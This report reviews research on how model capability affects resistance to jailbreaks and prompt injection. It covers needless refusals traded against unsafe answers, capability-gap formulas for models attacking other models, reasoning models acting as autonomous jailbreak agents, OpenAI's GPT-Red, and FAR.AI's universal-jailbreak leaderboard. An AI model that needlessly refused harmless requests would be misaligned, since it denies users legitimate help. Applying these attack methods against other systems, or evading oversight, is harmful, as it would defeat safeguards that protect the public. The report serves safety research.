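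| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (%) | Needless refusals of harmless requests (%) | Main effect of turning reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 | 6.0 | More compliance |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 | 21.2 | More compliance |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 | 38.5 | More compliance |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 | 44.9 | More refusal |

The models with fewer unsafe answers had more needless refusals, and reasoning mostly moved each model along this trade-off. To measure the effect of reasoning, the researchers generated 32 responses to each request with reasoning on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority outcomes. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome both ways. Where the outcome changed, three of the models became more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. No model clearly improved on both measures.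 Forcing the models to reason past their normal stopping point made little further difference.

None of the nine published defences reduced both unsafe answers and needless refusals in any of the four models. Three of the defences insert safety reminders or checks while a model reasons, and six retrain the model. One retraining method lowered Qwen3-8B's unsafe answers from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its needless refusals from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another lowered GPT-OSS-20B's needless refusals from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its unsafe answers from 26.5% to 71.7%.

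These models have at most about 20 billion parameters, and Ri and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones may behave differently. But their results are a reason to be cautious when the evidence that reasoning makes a model safer covers only harmful requests, as much of the evidence from o1-preview and o1-mini does. The arithmetic tests avoid this weakness, because a model that refused to answer would not have solved the user's problem.

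### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the rules the models had to follow. Extra reasoning helped most when the rule was clear but applying it took some work, such as when a model had to separate its real instructions from a long passage of misleading ones. It helped little when the rule was vague, and it should also help little when a request is so obviously harmful that the model would refuse at once.

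*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports a result that fits this account. It tested GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B, on requests whose harmful aim the model had to piece together. The model responded safely 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. Most of the unsafe responses at low effort came from cases where the model had worked out the aim but had not recognised it as harmful. The improvement was larger for requests that took more steps to piece together. Some of the gain may be general caution, since GPT-OSS-20B refused more harmless requests when it reasoned more, but the errors at low effort suggest that better recognition played a part.

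Whether a model's reasoning is visible changes what counts as a failure. A model can think through a dangerous request and then refuse it. An attacker may still get help from the reasoning if it is public, but nobody outside the company learns anything from it if it stays hidden and the model took no action along the way. More reasoning can therefore make the same model safer in one product and less safe in another.

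The remaining differences depend on the model, probably more on its training than on its maker. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall written safety policies and reason about them before it answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented training of this kind for the distilled DeepSeek models. This difference may explain why GPT-OSS-20B settled on refusal more gradually, and why more reasoning made it refuse more often but made other models comply more often.

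The comparison by Li and colleagues is consistent with this. The three safest models they tested were the two GPT-OSS models and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. They also warn that distillation can systematically weaken safety, and Qwen3-8B, the most compliant model in the table above, is a distilled model from the same company as Qwen3-Next. A developer therefore cannot assume that a result for one reasoning model will hold for another, even within a product line.

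### Newer models

Current models resist attacks far better than o1-preview did, but companies' reports rarely show how much of that resistance comes from reasoning. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives one direct comparison. When the model operated a computer, single injection attempts succeeded 0.43% of the time with extended reasoning and 0.39% with standard reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 12.0% and 14.4%. These differences are weak evidence of any effect from extended reasoning, because they are small and go in opposite directions, and the summary gives conflicting figures for another benchmark.

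VentureBeat reports a larger contrast for Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards. Because both the environment and the reasoning differed, this does not show that reasoning made the model more vulnerable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that reasoning helps OpenAI's models resist attempts to bypass safety rules. The card breaks down jailbreak results by type of attack and number of attempts, but not by reasoning effort. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques for the improvement.

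## Skill at attacking other models

A model can use a long chain of thought to plan an attack on another model as well as to resist one. To measure how well a model persuades other models to give harmful help, researchers have to let it try, so the capability test is itself an attack.

### Testing pairs of models

Panfilov and colleagues used 22 open models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families as attackers. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to psychology. The attackers scored between 15% and 62%. The 29 targets included stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

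Models with safety training often refuse to attack other models, so a capable attacker could look unskilled because it refused. The researchers therefore removed the attackers' refusal training before the test and left the targets' safeguards in place. Removing the refusal training changed the attackers' MMLU-Pro scores by at most four percentage points.

Each attacker tried to get help with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, using published methods in which one model writes prompts for another. Each method allowed up to 25 attempts per request, and one success was enough. The researchers kept the best method's result for each pair of attacker and target. By the formula for repeated attempts, a success rate of 31% over 25 attempts would mean about 1.5% per attempt.

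An attacker's average success rate across all targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The paper gives the rank correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another.

To see how much the target's ability mattered, the researchers took the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against each target. This rate fell slowly as targets' scores rose to 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and sharply above that. An S-shaped curve explained 83% of the variation in this rate (R² = 0.83) when the researchers excluded four early Llama models, which were much harder to attack than their scores suggested.

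Part of the sharp fall may come from weaker testing of the closed models, which were also the most capable targets. To limit costs, the researchers left out two of their four methods on these models and used a third only with their most capable attackers. The two omitted methods had worked comparatively well on well-defended open models. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if both validly measure the same thing. By that standard, comparisons among the open targets are more reliable than comparisons between open and closed ones.

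When the researchers repeated one method with 50 requests from ClearHarm, a collection of unambiguously harmful requests, all the attackers succeeded more often, but success varied with capability in much the same way as before.

### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues turned these results into an equation that predicts how often an attacker will succeed. It uses the logit, which converts a number p between 0 and 1 into one with no upper or lower limit:

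logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 2.2, and 0.99 becomes about 4.6. On this scale, improving from 90% to 99% counts as much as improving from 50% to 92%. The researchers wanted this because an extra point is harder to gain near the top of a benchmark.

They define the capability gap, δ, as the difference between the two models' converted scores:

δ = logit(attacker's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score)

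The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable and negative when the target is. For each target, they then fitted a straight line to the results of all its attackers:

logit(attack success rate) = k·δ + b

Here k is how strongly success depends on the gap, and b sets the success rate of an attacker exactly as capable as the target. Converting the line back to percentages gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest in the middle.

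Take Llama 3.1 8B as the target. It scores 0.41 on MMLU-Pro, and its fitted line has k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. The strongest attacker, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, scores 0.62. The calculation is:

- The converted scores are logit(0.62) = 0.49 and logit(0.41) = −0.36.
- The gap is 0.49 − (−0.36) = 0.85.
- The line gives 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.80.
- Converted back, 0.80 is a success rate of about 69%.

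A weaker attacker, Vicuna 7B, scores 0.21. Its gap is −0.96, and the predicted success rate is only 14%.

The same target is therefore fairly safe from one attacker and unsafe from another. If a company had released Llama 3.1 8B when Vicuna 7B was the best available attacker, a safety test would have given a reassuring result, but that result would have gone out of date as soon as someone released the larger Qwen model, even though Llama had not changed. Going by the same line, an attacker scoring 0.80 would succeed about 89% of the time.

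A fixed attacker should find more capable targets harder to attack. If attackers and new targets improve at the same pace, the gap between them stays constant, and the equation predicts no change in the success rate against the newest models. The risk is to older models still in use, especially open ones, because their developers cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### A forecast for human attackers

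People who test models by hand are attackers whose ability stays roughly fixed. Panfilov and colleagues represent such a person with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and assume that future models will score higher. They predict attack success with what they call the median line across targets (k = 1.73, b = −0.79), leaving out the four early Llama models.

Their appendix suggests a less optimistic forecast. It lists separate values of k and b for each of 27 targets. Without the same four Llama models, the medians are k = 1.45 and b = 1.23. The table shows what each pair of values implies for the human attacker.

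| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Success with k = 1.73, b = −0.79 (%) | Success with k = 1.45, b = 1.23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64 | 91 |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31 | 77 |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11 | 53 |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 1 | 9 |

Both forecasts decline, but one declines much sooner than the other. With the second pair of values, a human would still succeed on about half the requests to a model that scored 0.95.

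The decline also depends on how one defines the gap. The researchers compared four definitions, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted the data slightly better than the logit gap, with an average R² of 0.62 against 0.60. They chose the logit gap because they expect it to describe progress near the top of the scale better, though few of their models scored that high. With the logarithm of the ratio, a human at 0.898 would be only 0.11 behind a perfect target. Mistral Small, one of the study's stronger attackers, was about that far behind the strongest Qwen target, so the forecast decline would be much smaller.

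An exam score is also a poor guide to a person's skill at finding jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people learn as they go and can reuse a trick that worked on one request for another, while the attackers in the study started over with each request. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an article from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's red team has found successful jailbreaks for every model it has tested.

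### Where the curve fits badly

The R² of 0.83 applies to the highest success rate against each target, and the lines for individual targets fit less well. In the comparison of definitions, the logit gap explained 60% of the variation in success rates on average, but only 29% for OpenAI's o3 and 31% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Developers would most want a forecast for these strong targets. Every attacker in the study was less capable than the closed reasoning models it attacked, so the data do not include attacks on those models by equally capable ones. However, a curve fitted only to attacks on Qwen2.5 models closely matched the success rates against reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, which is some evidence that the curve extends to strong targets.

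The four models that did not fit the general trend are the three sizes of Llama 2 and the first 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Their fitted lines imply that an equally capable attacker would succeed on only 2% to 14% of requests, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1 8B. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 resisted attacks because Meta had made it so overcautious that it sometimes refused harmless requests. They think Llama 3 8B had probably been trained on attacks. Later Llama models fit the trend.

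MMLU-Pro scores therefore predict resistance only when safety training has improved roughly in line with general ability. A weak model can be very hard to jailbreak if its developer makes that a priority. When a strong model resists, we can't tell from its score whether it understands requests better or is newer and has had better safety training. Panfilov and colleagues wanted to measure defence by the computing power spent on safety training, but companies rarely disclose it.

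In later work on persuasion, a stronger attacker also helped only up to a point. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) had models try to talk other models out of their refusals on six topics in five-turn conversations. Against a small Qwen model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 succeeded 95% of the time, and a copy of the target succeeded 78% of the time. Weak attackers almost never succeeded against stronger targets, as expected from the capability gap. But larger Qwen attackers were not reliably better than smaller ones, and on two topics, including Holocaust denial, refusals held even against Opus 4.7.

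### Persuasion or technical skill

Panfilov and colleagues also found that an attacker's average success correlated most strongly with its scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, which they define to include health, psychology and philosophy. Correlations with science and engineering scores were weaker overall. They speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, as human con artists do, and recommend that developers test models for these abilities.

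The evidence for this is indirect. Capable models score well on nearly every subject, so all the correlations were high and the differences between them are hard to interpret. Answering exam questions about psychology is a different skill from persuading someone. The study also used attacks modelled on human tactics such as role play and emotional appeals, which may have favoured attackers with social knowledge.

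*PsychJail* (2026) tested the idea more directly by giving an attacker knowledge of human persuasion. The attacker succeeded 87.3% of the time on average against four targets and outperformed the rival methods on all four. Each target was vulnerable to different kinds of persuasion, so an attack that worked on one did not always work on another.

Prompt injection seems to require a different skill. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) again found that more capable models were better attackers, in a comparison that included a much newer model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the best attackers generally scored well on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. An injection has to make an agent treat planted text as part of its task, which may depend more on understanding how the agent's software works than on persuasion.

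If both results hold, no single score can measure skill at attacking. A developer who tested a model only for persuasion could miss its ability to hijack agents, while a hacking test alone could miss its ability to talk a chatbot out of a refusal.

### Reasoning models as attackers

The attackers in the capability-gap study were ordinary chat models using methods designed by people. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether reasoning models could plan and carry out attacks on their own. They gave four models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) a goal and general instructions, then left each to hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets. They did not remove the attackers' safety training.

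The goals came from 70 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, weapons and self-harm. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every response for harm from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also targets, so they graded some of their own responses, but on a sample of 100 responses, the three judges' average scores agreed closely with the researchers' scores.

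The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a response with the maximum score from at least one target. Each request was tried with 36 pairs of attacker and target models for ten turns per pair, so it had 360 chances to succeed. The share of responses with the maximum score was far lower, ranging from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime. The headline rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attack works.

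The attacking models differed greatly in skill. DeepSeek-R1 got the maximum score from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had obtained harmful content and stopped attacking, so its score understates its capability.

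Reasoning probably helps an attacker plan a conversation when it has no ready-made method, but it does not guarantee that the attacker will be effective. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning was essential, because DeepSeek-V3, a model without extended reasoning, did badly as an attacker. On ten of the requests, only 4 of the 900 responses it obtained had the maximum score. But its average harm score was 0.89, higher than the 0.55 that Qwen3 235B achieved with reasoning on the full set.
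Testing one model without extended reasoning is also not enough to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences in training, and many of the successful attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' work were not reasoning models.

The targets' results fit the capability gap only loosely. At least one of the four attackers got a maximum-score response from Claude 4 Sonnet on 2 of the 70 requests, and from DeepSeek-V3 on 63. Llama 3.1 70B was the second most resistant target despite being one of the oldest, with attacks succeeding on 33% of requests, compared with 71% for the more recent Gemini 2.5 Flash.

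Adding a fixed safety instruction to every message the target received weakened the attacks considerably. When the researchers tested this defence against DeepSeek-R1 on ten requests, only 5 of 900 attack messages got a response with the maximum harm score, and the average of the highest harm scores fell from 4.0 to 2.6. They did not measure whether the instruction made the targets less helpful.

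Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models undermines the safeguards of earlier ones. Their experiment does not measure this trend, because it compares attackers from roughly the same period. The capability-gap curve supports the warning for models already in use, but it also implies that more capable targets will resist attacks better.

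### Models trained to attack

Developers can also train a model specifically to attack others, which may improve its skill at attacking without changing its general ability. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their equation may not account for such a jump in skill. They thought the risk was limited in 2025, because attackers trained against one target often did poorly against newer ones.

Other research had already found exceptions. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks transferred very well to larger Llama models and to some extent to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained a Qwen model of the same size, which became a better attacker than the original version, even for goals that were not in its training.

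OpenAI did this on a far larger scale with GPT-Red, an attacker trained from GPT-5.5. GPT-Red learned by attacking a varied group of models that were learning to resist it (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). In a prompt-injection test against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

Part of GPT-Red's advantage came from being able to try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had only one attempt and no access to the target. It did much better with access, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

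GPT-Red succeeded against nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. Those models had not changed, but OpenAI now had a much stronger attacker to test them with. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the same kind of scenario, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

GPT-5.6 is more capable than its predecessors, but its resistance also came from training on the attacks, so its success does not show that capability alone protects a target. The protection carried over only partly to types of attack and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, where GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks for harmful content than on prompt injection, so these results are weaker evidence about requests for dangerous help.

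## Whether growing capability weakens safeguards overall

New models often differ from their predecessors in both ability and safety training, as GPT-5.6 did, and either difference could change how well they resist attacks. The five cases covered so far isolate the effect of capability better than comparisons of finished products can.

### The five cases compared

The table shows what tends to happen to a safeguard as each capability grows and nobody improves the safeguard.

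| Capability | Whose it is | Effect on the safeguard | How well established | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | Target's | Weakens, because an attacker needs fewer examples | Well for adding examples, less well for larger models | A refusal or warning added to the prompt; fine-tuning, up to the lengths it covers |
| Using long contexts | Target's | Leaves room for many-shot attacks; refusal often weakens as the prompt fills up | Found in most models tested, with exceptions | Safety training on long prompts |
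| Decoding disguised requests | Target's | Weakens once the model can read the disguise; answers may then lose less quality | Well for the threshold; results conflict beyond it | Safety training on disguises; classifiers that can read them |
| Reasoning at length | Target's | Usually strengthens if the rule is clear; changes little if it is vague | Well for clear rules, mixed for harmful requests | Reasoning that an attacker can read or divert |
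| Attacking other models | Attacker's | Weakens on a target that stays the same | Well, except for the strongest targets | Training the target on attacks |

For both learning from examples and reasoning, the capability test and the safety test have the same format and differ only in content. Adding harmful examples usually weakens the safeguard by making a harmful answer more likely, while more reasoning usually strengthens it by helping the model apply a clear rule. Developers therefore can't tell from the shared format whether the safeguard will weaken or strengthen.

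Long contexts and disguised requests involve a capability threshold, and the effects beyond it are less predictable. The capability belongs to the attacker only in the last case.

Researchers measured growth in capability either by comparing models or by giving a single model more examples, more text or more time to reason. Experiments on examples, long contexts and reasoning mostly used the second method, which shows what happens when someone uses more of a capability the model already has. It doesn't show that next year's model will be easier to attack, which would require comparing models.

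Comparisons of safeguards across models of different capability are relatively few, and their results vary. In one Claude family, larger models learned harmful behaviour from fewer examples, but the results for ciphers are mixed. The most consistent pattern across models is that stronger attackers succeed more often.

The five cases therefore support only the limited claim that growing capability makes some new attacks possible and some old ones easier if the safeguards stay the same. Safeguards in commercial products rarely stay the same.

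### Capability scores and resistance to attack

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, and warned that companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Some of the benchmarks tested things like moral knowledge, where more capable models have an advantage, so a high score on them is little evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker.

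The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks by people in a public competition. Capability, as measured by GPQA, explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says that more capable models tended to resist jailbreaks slightly better. He recalls that some people had expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough to stop giving harmful help, but concludes that this has not been the main source of improvement.

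Capability may affect how easily a model can be attacked even if the two are only weakly correlated across products. For example, greater capability could make models easier to attack, while the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on defence. These two effects could cancel out, leaving almost no correlation. To separate them, researchers would need to compare models with the same capability and different safeguards, or the reverse.

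### Time to find a jailbreak

The institute also records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests. For two leading models released six months apart, the time needed to find one for requests about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The experts broke the older model with an attack that was already public but had to develop a new one for the newer model.

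This fortyfold increase comes from only two models, and Davies calls expert time a rough measure. The increase also doesn't measure how useful the answers were. UK AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. This fits the small losses of ability that Zhu and colleagues measured in the strongest Claude models.

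Davies describes a single model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. General capability cannot explain this thirtyfold difference, because it was the same in both cases. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects.

Some subjects may also be easier to protect. UK AISI points out that when a kind of request has few legitimate uses, a company can block more of it without hindering ordinary users. But the time needed to jailbreak a model also varied between companies for the same subject. Among recent models, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours.

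### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard*, in which its researchers Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested products from four companies against the same attacks. They assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them in 1,500 ways. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) chose the other 500.

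The attacks went through each company's own interface, so a harmful answer had to get past any filters as well as the model's refusal training. The requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 in each domain.

A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain, so it could qualify even if it worked only on requests about explosives. To limit costs, the researchers first tried every combination on 8 requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. They then tested these on 24 requests, and tried the ones that passed on all 72.

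| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Expert and random attacks both worked well against the same models in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

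The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and tries combinations at random, starting with a cheap screening test. Timm and colleagues correct for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick reveal less than ten different weaknesses. Different assumptions changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

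The automated judge probably undercounted successes. In a check against human labels, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, including a third of those in biology. By the formula for judge error in the first section, an attack that worked on every biology request would have a measured success rate of about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

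The judge may miss fewer answers when an attack works very well, and ten of the expert's combinations passed the biology test on Grok 4.3, an earlier model. But a count of zero is weaker evidence in biology than in cyberattacks, where the judge missed only 11% of successes. Random search found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

Judge error is less likely to explain the clean results of the best-defended products. The human check included 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks among them after a second review.

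Timm and colleagues did not test whether the harmful answers were accurate. They argue that nobody can rely on the jailbreak tax for safety because it disappears as models improve. This claim goes further than Zhu and colleagues' results, in which even the strongest model lost some accuracy and an agent working in cipher lost much more. But the tax is unlikely to change the ranking of the products, because the differences between them were so large.

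### Why finding none gives only a lower bound

If a share p of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random tries would be (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. After 1,000 failures, a researcher can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations are universal jailbreaks.

An attacker choosing at random would then have to try more than 300 combinations on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues convert this kind of limit into a minimum cost of about $14,200. The true cost could be far higher, or there could be no universal jailbreak. But the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so even if only one in a million works, there would be more than 100 universal jailbreaks.

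The minimum is the same for every model and domain in which the random search found nothing, including biology requests to Grok 4.5. It depends on how much the researchers searched, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol has the stronger safeguards.

It also applies only to an attacker who searches in this way. The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

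Two of the companies' models had in fact been vulnerable not long before:

- The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.
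- The US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions, and the jailbreak no longer worked. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

In both cases, the safeguards changed within weeks or months, much faster than a company usually replaces a model. A leaderboard result therefore goes out of date when a company updates its filters, even if the model stays the same.

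### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

Successive models from one company allow a closer comparison than rival products. FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 combinations on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, both from SpaceXAI. In biology, the number of universal jailbreaks among the expert's combinations fell from ten to zero. In the other four domains, the numbers were similar or higher, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

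A general effect of capability would not easily explain this pattern. If progress had weakened safeguards in every domain, biology should also have become easier to attack, and if it had strengthened them, safeguards in the other domains should have improved. Extra protection only for biology would explain the difference, and companies have often prioritized biology. But the leaderboard doesn't show what SpaceXAI changed, and the judge's high miss rate in biology makes the exact numbers uncertain.

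The same comparison does not show whether safeguards changed at Anthropic and OpenAI. The test found no universal jailbreaks in their new models or in their previous ones, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so any difference between generations was too small for the test to detect.

### How investment can outweigh the trend

A short calculation shows how a model can become easier to jailbreak while the product built on it becomes safer. Suppose that a share a of attacks get past the model's own refusal, and that a share b of those also get past the classifiers around it. The share of attacks that succeed against the product is:

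success rate = a·b

In an invented example, a new model reads disguised requests better than the old one, and the share of attacks that get past the model's own safeguards rises from 10% to 20%. Over the same period, the company improves its classifiers, and the share of those attacks that also get past the classifiers falls from 50% to 5%. An experiment on the model alone would correctly find that it had become twice as easy to attack, even though the success rate against the whole product had fallen from 5% to 1%.

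The five trends are probably compatible with the results for whole products because the two measure different things. The trends describe a model's own responses when other things stay equal, while the leaderboard and the institute's red team test the whole product, including every safeguard the company has added. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic released classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of safeguards with ChatGPT Agent that July.

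The evidence that investment matters most is still indirect. Companies don't publish how much they spend on each safeguard, so nobody has plotted spending against resistance to attack. The evidence comes from large differences in resistance within a single model or between similar products, which general capability can't readily explain.

Extra layers also help less when one capability defeats several of them at once. UK AISI notes the risk that a weaker monitoring model may be unable to read an encoding that the main model can. In that case, better decoding by the main model would increase both a and b in the calculation above. A company that upgrades its main model but keeps an old classifier could lose much of the protection it had.

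Timm and colleagues recommend adding monitors that read a model's hidden reasoning or internal activity, since these may reveal harmful help that the final answer disguises. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the institute's tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents, including through their written reasoning, are weakening in newer models.

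Strong filters may also block legitimate work. FAR.AI's rankings used only harmful requests, so a product that refused every chemistry question would have done perfectly in that domain. A newer index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, including under common attacks.

The most capable models of late 2026 still differ by company in how well they resist jailbreaks. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, estimates that a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If repeated attempts were independent, at least one of 20 would succeed about 25% of the time against Astra and 69% against Neon. Checks on who holds an account could stop many attackers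 before their twentieth attempt, but a test of responses alone would not measure that protection.

Developers of open models have far fewer ways to offset the trends. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off the classifiers around it and cheaply remove its trained refusals. UK AISI found much less progress in protecting open models than in protecting the best-defended closed ones.

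## What dangerous-capability evaluations should measure

A company can repair a safeguard in time only if it notices that a growing capability has weakened that safeguard. Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, rather than how quickly it learns from examples or whether it still refuses a harmful request at the end of a long prompt.

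### What companies test for

Companies choose dangerous-capability tests to fit their safety policies, which set thresholds for specific dangers. A model that reaches a threshold needs new safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists such thresholds as a common element.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, which cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and the automation of research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and models that escape human control. None of the three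 companies sets a threshold for in-context learning, context length, or the ability to decode disguised text.

Google DeepMind expects to evaluate abilities that contribute to many risks, such as reasoning and tool use. In April 2026, it also set a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that threshold when the company can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could get around basic oversight and significantly undermine human control.

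OpenAI most directly links an ability to the safeguards that depend on it. Its "research categories" can include abilities that cause no severe harm themselves but could undermine the safeguards against other dangers. In-context learning fits that description well, but OpenAI has not listed it. The nearest entry, "Undermining Safeguards", covers models that deceive their overseers or sabotage the controls on them. But in many-shot jailbreaking, the user attacks the safeguards and the model only has to learn from the prompt.

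OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025 and was still using it in September 2026, when the company announced that Astra had reached the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework because it needs a broader approach (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code singles out four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

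The Code's rules for running tests also deal with general abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that companies must try to bring out as much of a model's ability as a likely attacker could, for example by varying its reasoning effort, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. A weapons test at low reasoning effort could therefore fall short of the Code. But a company could follow this rule carefully and still not learn whether the model's refusals hold at the settings it tested.

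### What triggers a new test

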